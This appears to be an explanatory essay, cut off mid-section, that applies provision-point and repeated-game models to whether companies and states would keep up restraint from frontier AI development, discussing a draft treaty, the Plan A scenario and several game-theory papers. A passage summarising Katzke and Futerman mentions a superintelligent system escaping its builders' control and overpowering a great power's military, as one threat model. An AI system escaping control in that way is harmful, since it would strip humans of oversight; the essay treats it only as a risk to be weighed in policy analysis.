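# Whether provision-point models fit ongoing restraint from dangerous AI development

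## What a provision point is, and what AI restraint asks for

In a provision-point model, members of a group contribute toward a good that they will all share and that costs more than any one of them would pay. The whole group gets the good if contributions reach a set total, called the provision point, and nobody gets it otherwise. Economists have studied such models since the 1980s, mostly with fundraising for public projects in mind, and crowdfunding sites now use much the same rule.

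Restraint from dangerous AI development resembles a good of this kind. Restraint here means continuing to abstain from specified work at the frontier of AI, through either a full pause or a limit on pace, and a developer is any company or state able to do that work. If all developers hold back, everyone is safer, including people who gave up nothing, so each developer has a reason to leave the holding back to others. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe the companies racing towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as stuck in a collective action problem. They mention Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would happen without him. This reasoning appears to fail in a provision-point model where the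 good requires every contributor's share, because no contributor can then think that its own share makes no difference. Whether the same is true for AI depends on the model's assumptions.

### A footbridge that costs 60

A public good is open to everyone, whether or not they contributed. With a threshold public good, the group gets all of it once contributions reach a level called the provision point, and none of it below that level.

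Ten residents can build a footbridge for 60. Each values the bridge at 10, so it is worth 100 in total, and residents who don't pay can't be kept from using it. Each resident decides privately how much to contribute. A resident who pays *c* gains 10 − *c* if the total reaches 60 and loses *c* if it does not.

Suppose each of the ten residents pays 6. If one pays any less, the total falls below 60, the bridge isn't built, and that resident's gain of 4 becomes nothing or a loss. Paying more than 6 brings no extra benefit. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because no resident can do better by changing their own payment while the other nine keep theirs the same. It holds because every resident is pivotal, meaning that if any one of them paid less, all ten would lose the bridge. If each resident paid 7 instead, the fund would hold 70, and any one of them could pay nothing and still use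 the bridge, since the other nine would have paid 63. Nobody would be pivotal, so everyone would have a reason to pay less, and the arrangement would not be an equilibrium.

If nobody else pays, a single resident could fund the project only by spending 60 to gain 10, and any smaller contribution would be wasted. Nobody paying is therefore also an equilibrium, although all ten residents prefer the first one.

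Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, give the general conditions. An equal split is an equilibrium if each person's benefit (here 10) is at least as large as an equal share of the cost (here 6). An unequal split is also an equilibrium if it adds up to exactly the cost and nobody pays more than the good is worth to them. Eight residents could pay 7.5 each while two free ride, and the good would still be provided. None of the eight would have a reason to stop paying, since each is pivotal. The theory does not determine which of these many equilibria a group will reach, or who will free ride. If residents could pay only 7.5 or nothing, an equal split would be impossible, and the group would have to sort itself into payers and free riders.

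### Refunds and assurance contracts

A refund returns all contributions when the total misses the provision point. In the bridge example, the only change is that a resident who pays into a failed project ends with 0 instead of losing *c*. Splitting the cost at 6 each is still an equilibrium. Paying nothing is too, but it is now a weaker one. A resident who offers 6 when no one else contributes would lose it without a refund, but now gets it back and so is indifferent between offering 6 and offering nothing.

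In 1989, Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman addressed that weakness with the best-known result in this literature. They assumed a refund, contributions of any size, and residents who know the good's cost and its value to each of them. They then asked which equilibria survive two tests. The first rules out any choice that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, such as offering 12 for a bridge worth 10. The second, called trembling-hand perfection, keeps an equilibrium only if people would stick to their choices when there is a tiny chance that others slip. As Cadsby and Maynes summarise it, only the equilibria that supply the good pass both tests. Part of the intuition is that an offer of 6 loses nothing if the total falls short and gains 4 if the others happen to reach 54. The result does not determine how much each person pays, and it describes what careful reasoners would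 settle on, which may differ from what people do.

Cadsby and Maynes ran 45 laboratory sessions, each with ten students who received 10 tokens a round. One set-up resembled the footbridge example, with a provision point of 50 tokens and a reward of 7.5 for everyone if the group reached it. Two groups played this for 25 rounds without a refund. Their contributions fell almost to zero, and they never supplied the good. A group with a refund was still contributing 49.2 tokens on average in the last five rounds, but it reached 50 in only 7 of the 25 rounds. The pattern was sharper with a provision point of 75 and a reward of 10. Without a refund, contributions in the last five rounds averaged 2.2. With one, two groups averaged 73.8 and 65.9 but supplied the good only two and three times. These figures come from individual groups, so their exact values deserve little weight. The refund removed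 the fear of contributing for nothing, and people kept contributing. But they were still tempted to give slightly less and let others make up the difference, and a group that fell one token short went without the good just like a group that contributed nothing.

An assurance contract achieves a similar result through a pledge that binds its signers only if enough others sign, so no one pays until the group is large enough. An, Li and Liu (2017), in *Assurance Contracts in Threshold Public Goods Provision with Incomplete Information*, give the example of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which charges backers only if a project meets its funding goal. The pledge's trigger is the number of signers or sum of money needed to put it into force.

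The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version in 1998, the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser pays the signers something if the project fails. Suppose the bridge needs all ten residents to sign for 6 each, and the organiser promises 1 to every signer if anybody refuses. A resident who signs gains 4 if the other nine also sign and 1 if any of them refuses. Refusing gains nothing in either case, so signing is always better, and if everybody reasons this way the organiser never pays. This holds only if the contract requires all ten signatures. If nine were enough, a resident who expected the other nine to sign would do better to stay out.

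It also needs people to know how much the others value the good. An and colleagues dropped that condition in a case where two people each privately value a good at somewhere between 0 and 1, and the good costs 1. Without compensation, the pair supplied the good with a probability of 2/9. With a minimum contribution of one half, and the same amount in compensation if the good wasn't supplied, the probability rose to 1/2. But when both figures were below one half, the probability fell to zero, because each person did best by offering the minimum and collecting the compensation.

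### What the model assumes

All of this rests on features of the bridge that are easy to overlook. There are six, and the numbers will serve for reference.

1. Payment happens once.
2. No contributor can take a payment back after the group has reached the provision point.
3. Payments are visible, at least in total. The students in the laboratory chose in private, but an experimenter counted the tokens and nobody doubted the count.
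4. Everyone knows the provision point, and it does not move.
5. The set of contributors is fixed. No eleventh resident arrives whose refusal could bring down the bridge.
6. The good lasts once supplied.

The experiment's 25 rounds are consistent with Assumption 1 because each round was a separate purchase with new tokens. A group that failed in one round lost only that round's earnings and could try again in the next. This is very different from a single good that a group must keep contributing to and can lose permanently.

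### What two proposals ask of their members

Neither of the proposals below is in force, but each spells out what a member (a developer that has joined an agreement of restraint) would have to do.

In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, published a draft treaty to halt dangerous AI development. Its main prohibition limits the number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computer chips perform, that can be used in training, the process that produces an AI model. No one could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further. The first limit is below the state of the art in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would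 have to report it beforehand, hand over its code and data for review, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. Runs below 10²² operations would be unrestricted.

A cap on computation would do little if researchers kept finding ways to get more out of each operation, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover more efficient methods for training general-purpose systems, methods for spreading training over scattered sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, is still allowed.

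The draft treaty places obligations on states, which must bind every company and laboratory in their territory. The United States and China form an executive council that decides by consensus, and the treaty's technical staff answer to it. Other states join as parties. Those that stay out lose access to AI chips and chip-making equipment, and they remain exposed to "protective actions", which range up to military strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must extend to all countries, but their fifteen articles do not specify how many states must join before the treaty takes effect. In the commentary, they say only that no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China.

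Much of the text is about inspection. Within 120 days each party must find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia processor widely used for AI, and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is based on the training limits, since a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Parties must update their registers of chips every 90 days, announce transfers 14 days ahead, admit monitors to chip factories, and accept continuous checks on what the chips are doing. Inspectors may interview researchers, and parties must protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A party that suspects a hidden site may ask for a challenge inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's call. But the council calls inspections by consensus, which on a literal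 reading lets China or the United States block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly remedies this by having each of the two run an independent verification effort, with its own intelligence services and full access to the treaty body's information.

The second proposal asks for a slower pace. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released Plan A, a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The project's short announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Plan A forbids rapid intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, companies keep training new models under a capability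 ceiling that both countries raise together, and they pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. A LessWrong post, *plan a by ai 2040*, quotes a further limit, under which the participating countries may expand their total production of robots and computing power no more than fourfold a year.

The rest of the list of prohibitions stays open. Countries let one another see their research and negotiate when something alarms them. In one episode, American regulators want to ban a training practice that their Chinese counterparts consider harmless. The dispute reaches the two presidents, and after some threats and shouting both countries ban the practice. A critique of the scenario, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that this is solely a transparency mechanism, which leaves the outcome to bargaining power. Unlike a resident in the footbridge example, who knows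 that the bill is 6, a member of Plan A agrees to a list of prohibitions that others will help to write later.

Plan A binds the United States and China first. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that it eventually binds every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each government regulates its own companies, and the others check that it does. Astral Codex Ten treats the wider membership as a courtesy, arguing that no third country can do much with AI. Scher and colleagues believe that a halt by the two powers alone would fail once the next developer caught up. The two proposals therefore differ on who the contributors are.

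The two proposals are closer than they first appear. Under Plan A, the two powers take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones (the team expects to find 98.5 percent) and move them into licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors. Developers publish what they do in their research clusters, including model architectures and training methods, while activity in data centres that serve customers stays private. Both proposals also provide for putting chips out of use when cooperation ends. The Scher draft requires a withdrawing state to place its large chip clusters under control approved by the council or make them permanently inoperable. For Plan A, 80,000 Hours describes a rule that computing power built after the deal must be destructible if the deal collapses. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's chips, or new data centres could be placed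 in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The rule is meant to return both sides to roughly where they stood before the deal, so that years of accumulated chips do not make a renewed race faster than the original.

### The footbridge and the treaty

Members of these agreements have to keep contributing for as long as they belong (assumption 1). Each month, they contribute by not starting a training run and not taking the lead, and each month of abstention provides about a month of the good. Both proposals do come to an end or allow members to leave.

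Restraint also differs from the bridge in that a member can withdraw what it has promised but not yet given (assumption 2). The Scher draft leaves AI chips in place and running because they are useful, and it acknowledges the worry that a country which decided to break out could therefore move quickly. A further difference is that nobody can refund the restraint a member has already given. If a developer abstains from March to June and the agreement fails in July, it cannot get those months back.

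The pages of inspection rules exist because assumption 3 fails. A payment leaves a trace, but abstaining means not doing something, and the other members have to make sure it isn't being done anywhere. Large data centres are hard to hide, but Scher and colleagues are less confident about detecting research, since work on a new approach to AI might take only a few people and ordinary hardware.

The word "threshold" could cause confusion in Assumption 4, because the Scher draft uses it for its limits on training, which define what each member must refrain from. A provision point is instead the amount of restraint, and the number of developers exercising it, that would be enough to keep the world safe. Nobody knows that figure. Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compares the situation to driving towards a cliff without knowing where the edge is. The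 figure also changes over time. By one estimate that the draft cites, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year, so a limit that is safe today becomes too loose if research continues. The treaty body may therefore tighten the limits immediately, for thirty days, before the council has to agree.

The same trend invalidates assumption 5. As dangerous systems take less computation to build and chips spread, companies and states that could not have built one when the agreement began become able to. Their restraint then becomes necessary too, though they may never have signed any agreement.

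Assumption 6 is perhaps the largest difference. A finished bridge stands even if the residents later fall out with one another, but safety from a technology that nobody has built lasts only until somebody builds it, even after years of faithful contributions. The commentary on the draft says that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once", where a breakout is a dash to superintelligence by a member or an outsider before the rest can respond.

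The footbridge was funded because it needed every payer's contribution, and because a refund or a conditional pledge removed the fear of paying for nothing. Would the same two conditions keep a developer abstaining in its thirtieth month, when it could resume in secret, cannot tell how many others must also abstain for the good to be provided, and cannot recover what it has already given up?

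## Whether being needed is enough to keep a member abstaining

A resident who withholds a needed share of the footbridge's cost loses the bridge and gets nothing in its place. A member that leaves a restraint agreement, which it can choose to do in any month, can gain a head start over those still abstaining. Whether being needed is enough to keep members in the agreement depends on how much that head start is worth and how long the others take to respond.

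### The condition for one more month

Suppose that nobody is safe unless every member abstains. In each month of joint restraint, a member gets a benefit *b* from the safety and gives up *c*, the income or power that further development would have brought, for a net gain of *b* − *c*. A member that breaks out gets *g* a month while the others still abstain, where *g* is the profits and power that come with a lead, minus any danger the breakout creates for the member itself. After *L* months the others respond by resuming development, and everyone races from then on. Payoffs are relative to a joint race, which counts as 0.

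Future gains count for less than present ones. If the discount factor *d* is 0.95 per month, a gain next month is worth 95 percent of the same gain today, and a gain in two months is worth about 90 percent. A member may discount future gains because it is impatient, or because a war or an election could end the agreement before they arrive.

A member that abstains for good gets *b* − *c* every month, which adds up to

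(*b* − *c*)(1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = (*b* − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

A member that breaks out now gets *g* for *L* months and nothing after that:

*g*(1 + *d* + … + *d*ᴸ⁻¹) = *g*(1 − *d*ᴸ) / (1 − *d*).

The two totals have the same denominator, so abstaining is at least as good if

*b* − *c* ≥ *g*(1 − *d*ᴸ).

The factor 1 − *d*ᴸ is the share of the discounted future that passes before the others respond. It is 0 if they respond at once and approaches 1 as their delay grows.

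If *g* is no larger than *b* − *c*, the condition holds for any delay and any degree of patience, without detection or threats. The footbridge is one such case, with *g* = 0. In these cases, being pivotal is reason enough to abstain, as in the provision-point model, even when members face the choice every month.

If *g* is larger, being pivotal is not enough to keep a member abstaining. The member knows that its breakout would end the safety for everyone, including itself, but the lead is worth more to it. It will keep abstaining only if it is patient and a breakout would draw a quick response.

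If *b* = 5, *c* = 2, *g* = 10 and *d* = 0.95, joint restraint is worth 3 a month. If the others respond after six months, the right-hand side is 10 × (1 − 0.95⁶) = 2.65, which is less than 3, so the member stays. If they take seven months, it rises to 3.02 and the member leaves, even though the group needs the member just as much.

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the pattern matters more than the example. The table shows the longest response time, in whole months, at which restraint worth 3 a month still holds.

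| Monthly gain from a breakout | *d* = 0.90 | *d* = 0.95 | *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | any | any | any |
| 5 | 8 | 17 | 91 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 35 |
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| 40 | none | 1 | 7 |

Patience makes a large difference. A member with a monthly discount factor of 0.95 values a benefit a year away at 54 percent of its present worth, while one with a factor of 0.99 values it at 89 percent. But a member will leave despite a quick response if breaking out brings in enough. At 0.95, more than 60 a month is enough even if the others need only one month to react.

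The formula also makes restraint look better than it is, because it treats the lead as worthless once the others respond. If the member in the six-month case keeps some lasting advantage, that advantage needs to be worth only about 10, the same as one more month of breakout, to make leaving the better choice.

The condition does not depend on past months. Thirty months of abstaining do not, by themselves, make a member less willing to continue, but they do not give it a greater stake in the agreement either. If *g* grows, perhaps because superintelligence is closer, the condition can fail in month thirty-one even though every member has kept to the agreement.

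### Racing stays an equilibrium

If the other members race this month, nobody is safe any more, so a member that abstains loses *c* and gains nothing. In the example, it ends the month at −2 instead of the 0 it would have got by racing. The same is true for every member, so a joint race is an equilibrium. This holds for any *g*, even where being pivotal is enough to sustain restraint.

Once the footbridge is built, the bad equilibrium in which nobody pays disappears. Restraint has no such end point, so even after thirty months of perfect compliance, members start the next month with the same two equilibria they began with. A credible rumour that one member is about to resume development could start a race among them all. The bridge also had a refund that weakened the bad equilibrium, and restraint has none.

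The members also depend on the bad equilibrium. Where *g* exceeds *b* − *c*, the prospect of the others racing in reply deters a breakout, and they would carry out that threat only because racing is their best choice once restraint has collapsed. Game theorists call the strategy of cooperating until somebody cheats, and never cooperating again after that, a grim trigger.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a similar result from a richer model. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than full speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of catastrophe that can grow with the gap. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its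 rival's does. Provided the risk stays below a ceiling, the firms can keep to the speed of safety research forever if and only if doing so is worth at least as much to each of them as if both raced. They can sustain this with a grim trigger strategy. The result matches the condition above with *L* at zero, since each firm immediately sees what the other is doing.

Fudenberg and Koh then model firms that see each other's progress only after a fixed delay. At intermediate levels of risk, these firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough, much as restraint in the example holds at six months and fails at seven. A firm that speeds up in secret also builds a lead that lasts after its rival finds out.

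Their model is more hopeful in one respect, because joint racing stops being an equilibrium if the hazard is high enough and progress is visible. The danger in the model comes only from the more capable firm, so a leader that slows down makes both firms safer for a while, even if the follower never slows. When the hazard is high, this temporary safety is worth losing the lead. If progress is hidden, joint racing is an equilibrium at every level of hazard, although by a weaker test that does not require the firms' threats to be credible.

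The argument that racing always remains an equilibrium assumes that one member's restraint achieves nothing by itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that this can be far from true. In its simulation of two rival countries, a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A twelve-month pause lowers the risk to 27 percent if both countries pause and to 29 percent if only the leader does, so the follower's restraint removes only two percentage points of risk in the first year. After twelve months the follower would overtake a leader that was pausing alone, so a longer pause needs both. These figures assume that the first country to arrive determines the outcome. If the follower still goes through its own takeoff, even a joint pause of 24 months leaves the risk at 79 percent, compared with 7 percent under the first assumption. The claim that everyone must abstain is therefore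 a simplification, and its accuracy depends on how long the restraint lasts and what happens after the first arrival.

### The comparison in dispute

The monthly choice is a prisoner's dilemma if *g* exceeds *b* − *c*, and an assurance game if it does not. Writers on AI also call the assurance game a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. In both games, everyone prefers joint restraint to a joint race, but a member that expects the others to race does best by racing too. The current race among companies and countries is therefore not evidence for one game over the other. The games differ only in what a member would do if it were certain that the others would abstain.

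The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that a member whose restraint is needed would abstain, provided it takes the risk seriously. In the essay's model, two sides each get a payoff of 0 if neither builds superintelligence. Winning the race with a system that stays under control is worth *W*, and losing to the other side is worth −*W*. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The winner loses control of its system with probability *q*, which causes a catastrophe worth −*D* to each side.

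A side that builds alone can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. That beats joint restraint if it is above 0, or in other words if

*q* < *W* / (*W* + *D*).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this boundary and an assurance game above it. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the boundary is 10 percent. The table gives one side's payoffs in that case, with *W* = 1 and *D* = 9.

| | Risk of 5 percent | Risk of 20 percent |
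|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It abstains while the other builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5 percent, a side that is sure the other will abstain gains 0.5 by breaking out, but at 20 percent it loses 1. In both columns, racing is better than being the only side abstaining.

How much a side would suffer from losing the race does not affect the boundary. Fear of defeat gives a side a reason to race if it thinks the other will, but no reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. This counts against the common argument that defeat would be so terrible that no agreement could hold.

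### How much risk it takes

The essay responds to a claim that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. Under its formula, the threshold is 50 percent only for someone who considers a catastrophe exactly as bad as victory is good. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and the essay concludes that, given the laboratory heads' own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible.

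That conclusion also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, someone who puts the risk at 10 percent is on the boundary between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. If it is 99 times as bad, the boundary falls to 1 percent, and the same person is well inside an assurance game. If it is only as bad as winning is good, that person is well inside a prisoner's dilemma. A commenter on the essay points out that the people who decide could gain a great deal from winning. A leader who expects superintelligence to bring a vastly longer life may weigh a 10 percent risk of death differently from a citizen who expects to live to 80 either way. The essay's reply is that most government decision-makers do not think about life extension, though company heads may.

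Another problem is that the essay uses the same *q* whether one side builds or both do. A developer with no close rival has time for precautions that it would skip in a race. Suppose a race carries a risk of 20 percent and a lone breakout, at a careful pace, only 5 percent. The right-hand column then applies to the race, but the left-hand column applies to a lone breakout, and its 0.5 gives a member reason to leave. The two sides could agree that racing is far too dangerous and still be in a prisoner's dilemma. In practice, a secret breakout might be just as hurried as a race, because the member would want to finish before anyone noticed. It is unclear which effect is stronger, and the case for an assurance game depends a good deal on the answer.

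Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar boundary, but with a middle zone. In one of their examples, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If the hazard is below 0.5, in the model's units, permanent joint restraint is not an equilibrium when each firm responds only to the two firms' current positions. Between 0.5 and 1, both restraint and racing are equilibria, and above 1 only restraint is. At 0.9, two equally capable firms would each get 0.40 per unit of current profit from restraint and about 0.34 from a race, but neither can reach the better outcome by slowing down alone. Faster safety research and greater patience both widen the range in which restraint is possible. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of a catastrophe, and they note that restraint would be easier for firms that also cared about others' losses.

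### What the winner gets

Another way to reach an assurance game is to argue that winning the race is worth less than it seems. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes two assumptions from people who want the United States to race and argues, without defending the assumptions, that anyone who accepts them should not want to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which would require a sudden leap in capability and a way around the other side's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states are well informed and rational, and put their own survival first.

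Katzke and Futerman see three obstacles to a state benefiting from a race for decisive military advantage. First, a rival that expects to lose its deterrent has good reason to attack the project before it is finished, even at some risk of war. Second, if the project survives, the state may lose control of a system that can, by assumption, defeat the armed forces of a great power. They don't estimate how likely this is, but argue that the risk is theoretically highest when capabilities advance fast enough to give a decisive advantage. Third, if the state keeps control, the few people who command the system would gain so much power that liberal democracy would probably not survive. On this argument, states should prefer joint restraint and race only if they believe that others will.

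The argument depends on states putting survival first. A government that wants only to be safe from its rivals gains little from a breakout beyond what joint restraint would have given it, but one that wants supremacy gains a great deal. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" to show why China and Russia would feel threatened. The quotation also suggests that some advocates of racing want more than survival, and they have less reason to hold back under this argument.

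The three obstacles are also unequal. American voters would lose from the end of liberal democracy, but a leader who would hold the new power perhaps would not, and an autocracy may not count it as a loss at all. The danger of an attack deters only a breakout that others can see. Katzke and Futerman think a secret project is probably impossible at the scale required. That is plausible while superintelligence needs enormous data centres, but becomes less so as the necessary computation shrinks. Only loss of control would harm every state in every kind of breakout, so the case depends on how likely loss of control is.

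Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, make the opposing case for the research organisation RAND. Despite the title, their model allows for both games. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first country gets *A* and the other gets a smaller amount *B*. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first, while a country that stays at baseline against an accelerating rival has a chance *x* of less than one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a shared cost, here called *h*, for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

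(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *h*,

and an assurance game if the shared cost is the larger of the two.

With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.3, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, a gain worth 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16. If the shared cost is 10, the country accelerates whatever its rival does. If the shared cost is 20, the country prefers to stay at the baseline as long as its rival does.

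Assuming that somebody will certainly develop AGI makes restraint look easier than it may be. Countries that show restraint in this model keep working toward AGI, only more slowly, and each keeps an even chance of the prize, so accelerating can never gain a country more than half the gap between *A* and *B*. Under a halt, a breakout could bring the whole prize to a country that would otherwise have had no AGI. If joint restraint leaves each side with 0, the shared cost has to exceed 100 rather than 16 to deter a breakout. If both sides expect the halt to end in a safe, slower competition worth 60 to each on average, it has to exceed only 40. So whether members keep to a halt depends partly on what they expect to follow it. Members give up less under a limit on pace, as in Plan A, than under a halt with no end in view.

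Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and otherwise it arrives and ends the game. Both countries stay at baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If ordinary profits along the way are the same at either pace, restraint holds as long as

*h* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The country that accelerates first now has an advantage for only one round, which matters only if AGI arrives in that round. With a shared cost of 10, the single-round game was a prisoner's dilemma, but in the repeated game restraint holds unless the chance of AGI in any one round, *p*, is above 62.5 percent. If the rival needs *L* rounds to respond, 1 − *p* becomes (1 − *p*)ᴸ, and the formula has the same form as the monthly condition at the start. With a 5 percent chance of AGI per round, restraint holds if the rival responds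 within 19 rounds.

An agreement can therefore survive even a prisoner's dilemma, as long as a country that breaks out is unlikely to succeed before the others respond. This calculation assumes that accelerating does not change the chance of AGI arriving. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their model, and it is a serious one here. If accelerating brings AGI closer, the country that breaks out also shortens the time in which its rival could punish it.

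Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root first models the United States and China in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the two sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. This only partly contradicts Abraham and colleagues. Repetition helps when a country that cheats has to face the others afterwards, but a weapon or first strike that disables them removes that prospect, which would make *L* infinite in the monthly condition. Cooperation can become possible in Root's model when it includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment. Here too, the outcome depends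 on how heavily catastrophe weighs against the winner's prize.

### A catastrophe that both sides share

Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that greater danger may not make restraint more attractive, though all of these models assume it does. Tan studies a contest in which each side decides when to deploy a dangerous technology and fears that the other will deploy first. A catastrophe harms both sides, so the harm enters both payoffs and drops out of the equilibrium condition. This creates what Tan calls a "suicide region", where rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows with the harm from a catastrophe, since greater harm makes deployment worse without making it less likely. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* likewise argues that because the whole world shares the risk of extinction while the winner alone gets the prize,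 the rational course is to ignore the risk.

The RAND numbers show when this is right. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries will suffer the shared harm whatever the other country does. The harm therefore drops out of the comparison, and matching the rival's pace is worth 16 whether the harm is 10 or 1,000. If the rival is at baseline, the country would bring the harm on itself by accelerating, so the full harm counts against doing so. The suicide region therefore describes two sides that each expect the other to accelerate. It shows how bad a race can become before the racers stop, but not that they would break an agreement they trusted. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find something similar among companies. Above a critical market size, firms in their model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.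 Persuading developers that AGI is a bad bet may therefore not stop them unless each also comes to believe that the others will stop.

The shared risk cancels only if a second racer doesn't add to it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) examines this for two players who can each press a button that starts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Suppose pressing is worth 1 to the player who presses and brings an expected loss of *r* to both. If *r* is ¾ and the losses from two presses add up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A player who presses alone gains ¼, but if both press, each loses ½.

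When *r* is 3/2, the answer depends on whether the losses from two presses add. If they do, pressing is a mistake whatever the other player does, because a player whose rival has pressed would drop from −3/2 to −2 by pressing as well. If they do not add, because one disaster is as bad as two, that player would improve from −3/2 to −½. The players are then in an assurance game, in which neither wants to press first but each would press if the other did.

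With a provision-point good, one missing share is enough to prevent the bridge from being built, and a second missing share does no further harm. Each member therefore has a strong reason to abstain while all the others do, but loses that reason as soon as one of them leaves. If each additional racer raised the danger, the remaining members would still have a reason to abstain after a breakout. Additional racers seem likely to raise the danger if it comes from accidents or misuse at many laboratories, but unlikely to if the first superintelligence decides everything, as the essay assumes.

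### The least worried member

The most direct claim for restraint comes from two pieces on the legal and policy site Just Security. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. But each state can choose only its own restraint, and in a prisoner's dilemma it does better by breaking out, even though it prefers mutual restraint to a race. For the claim to be true of each state separately, either the expected harm from a lone breakout has to outweigh the prize, or the other state has to be able to respond before the prize is won. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Verification is enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it also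 has to come early enough for the other states to act on it.

Roussel and colleagues are more guarded in *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of their 2026 paper on a ban on superintelligence. They argue that racing is not always the best choice and that a moratorium serves a state's own interest under identifiable conditions. They treat whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

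The models cannot settle this question, because the answer depends on beliefs that the two sides may not share. Most of the models above give both sides the same payoffs and the same view of the danger. Suppose instead that Washington puts the risk from a lone breakout at 20 percent and Beijing puts it at 5 percent, with the other payoffs as in the essay. Washington would abstain if it were sure Beijing would too, but Beijing would break out even if it were sure Washington would abstain. Since safety requires both to abstain, the agreement would fail. Governments may also exaggerate their worries in negotiations, so neither side can be certain which column of the table describes the other.

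Designing an agreement for a prisoner's dilemma is therefore safer, even if most members are probably in an assurance game. Such an agreement may still work. On the essay's figures, a successful breakout is worth 0.5 to Beijing, but if Washington responds in time and turns it into an ordinary race, Beijing gets −0.45. A breakout therefore has a negative expected value for Beijing once the chance of a timely response is above about 53 percent.

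## What changes when a contribution can be taken back

A developer that abstains from frontier work keeps its chips and researchers and can put them back to work at any time, so its contribution is reversible, unlike a payment toward a finished footbridge. The monthly condition for continued restraint assumed that both the member tempted to leave and the others who would respond had this freedom. Would the members do better if none of them could take anything back?

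### Planks that can be carried off

People sometimes take apart even solid public goods. They have dug up cobbled roads and built houses with the stones, as Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) mention in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*. Their model shows how the possibility of withdrawal affects a group.

Three people share a stock of a good that does not wear out. Each period, each person receives 20 tokens and keeps them or adds them to the stock. A stock of *S* gives each person a benefit worth 4√*S* tokens per period. A token next period is worth 75 percent of a token now.

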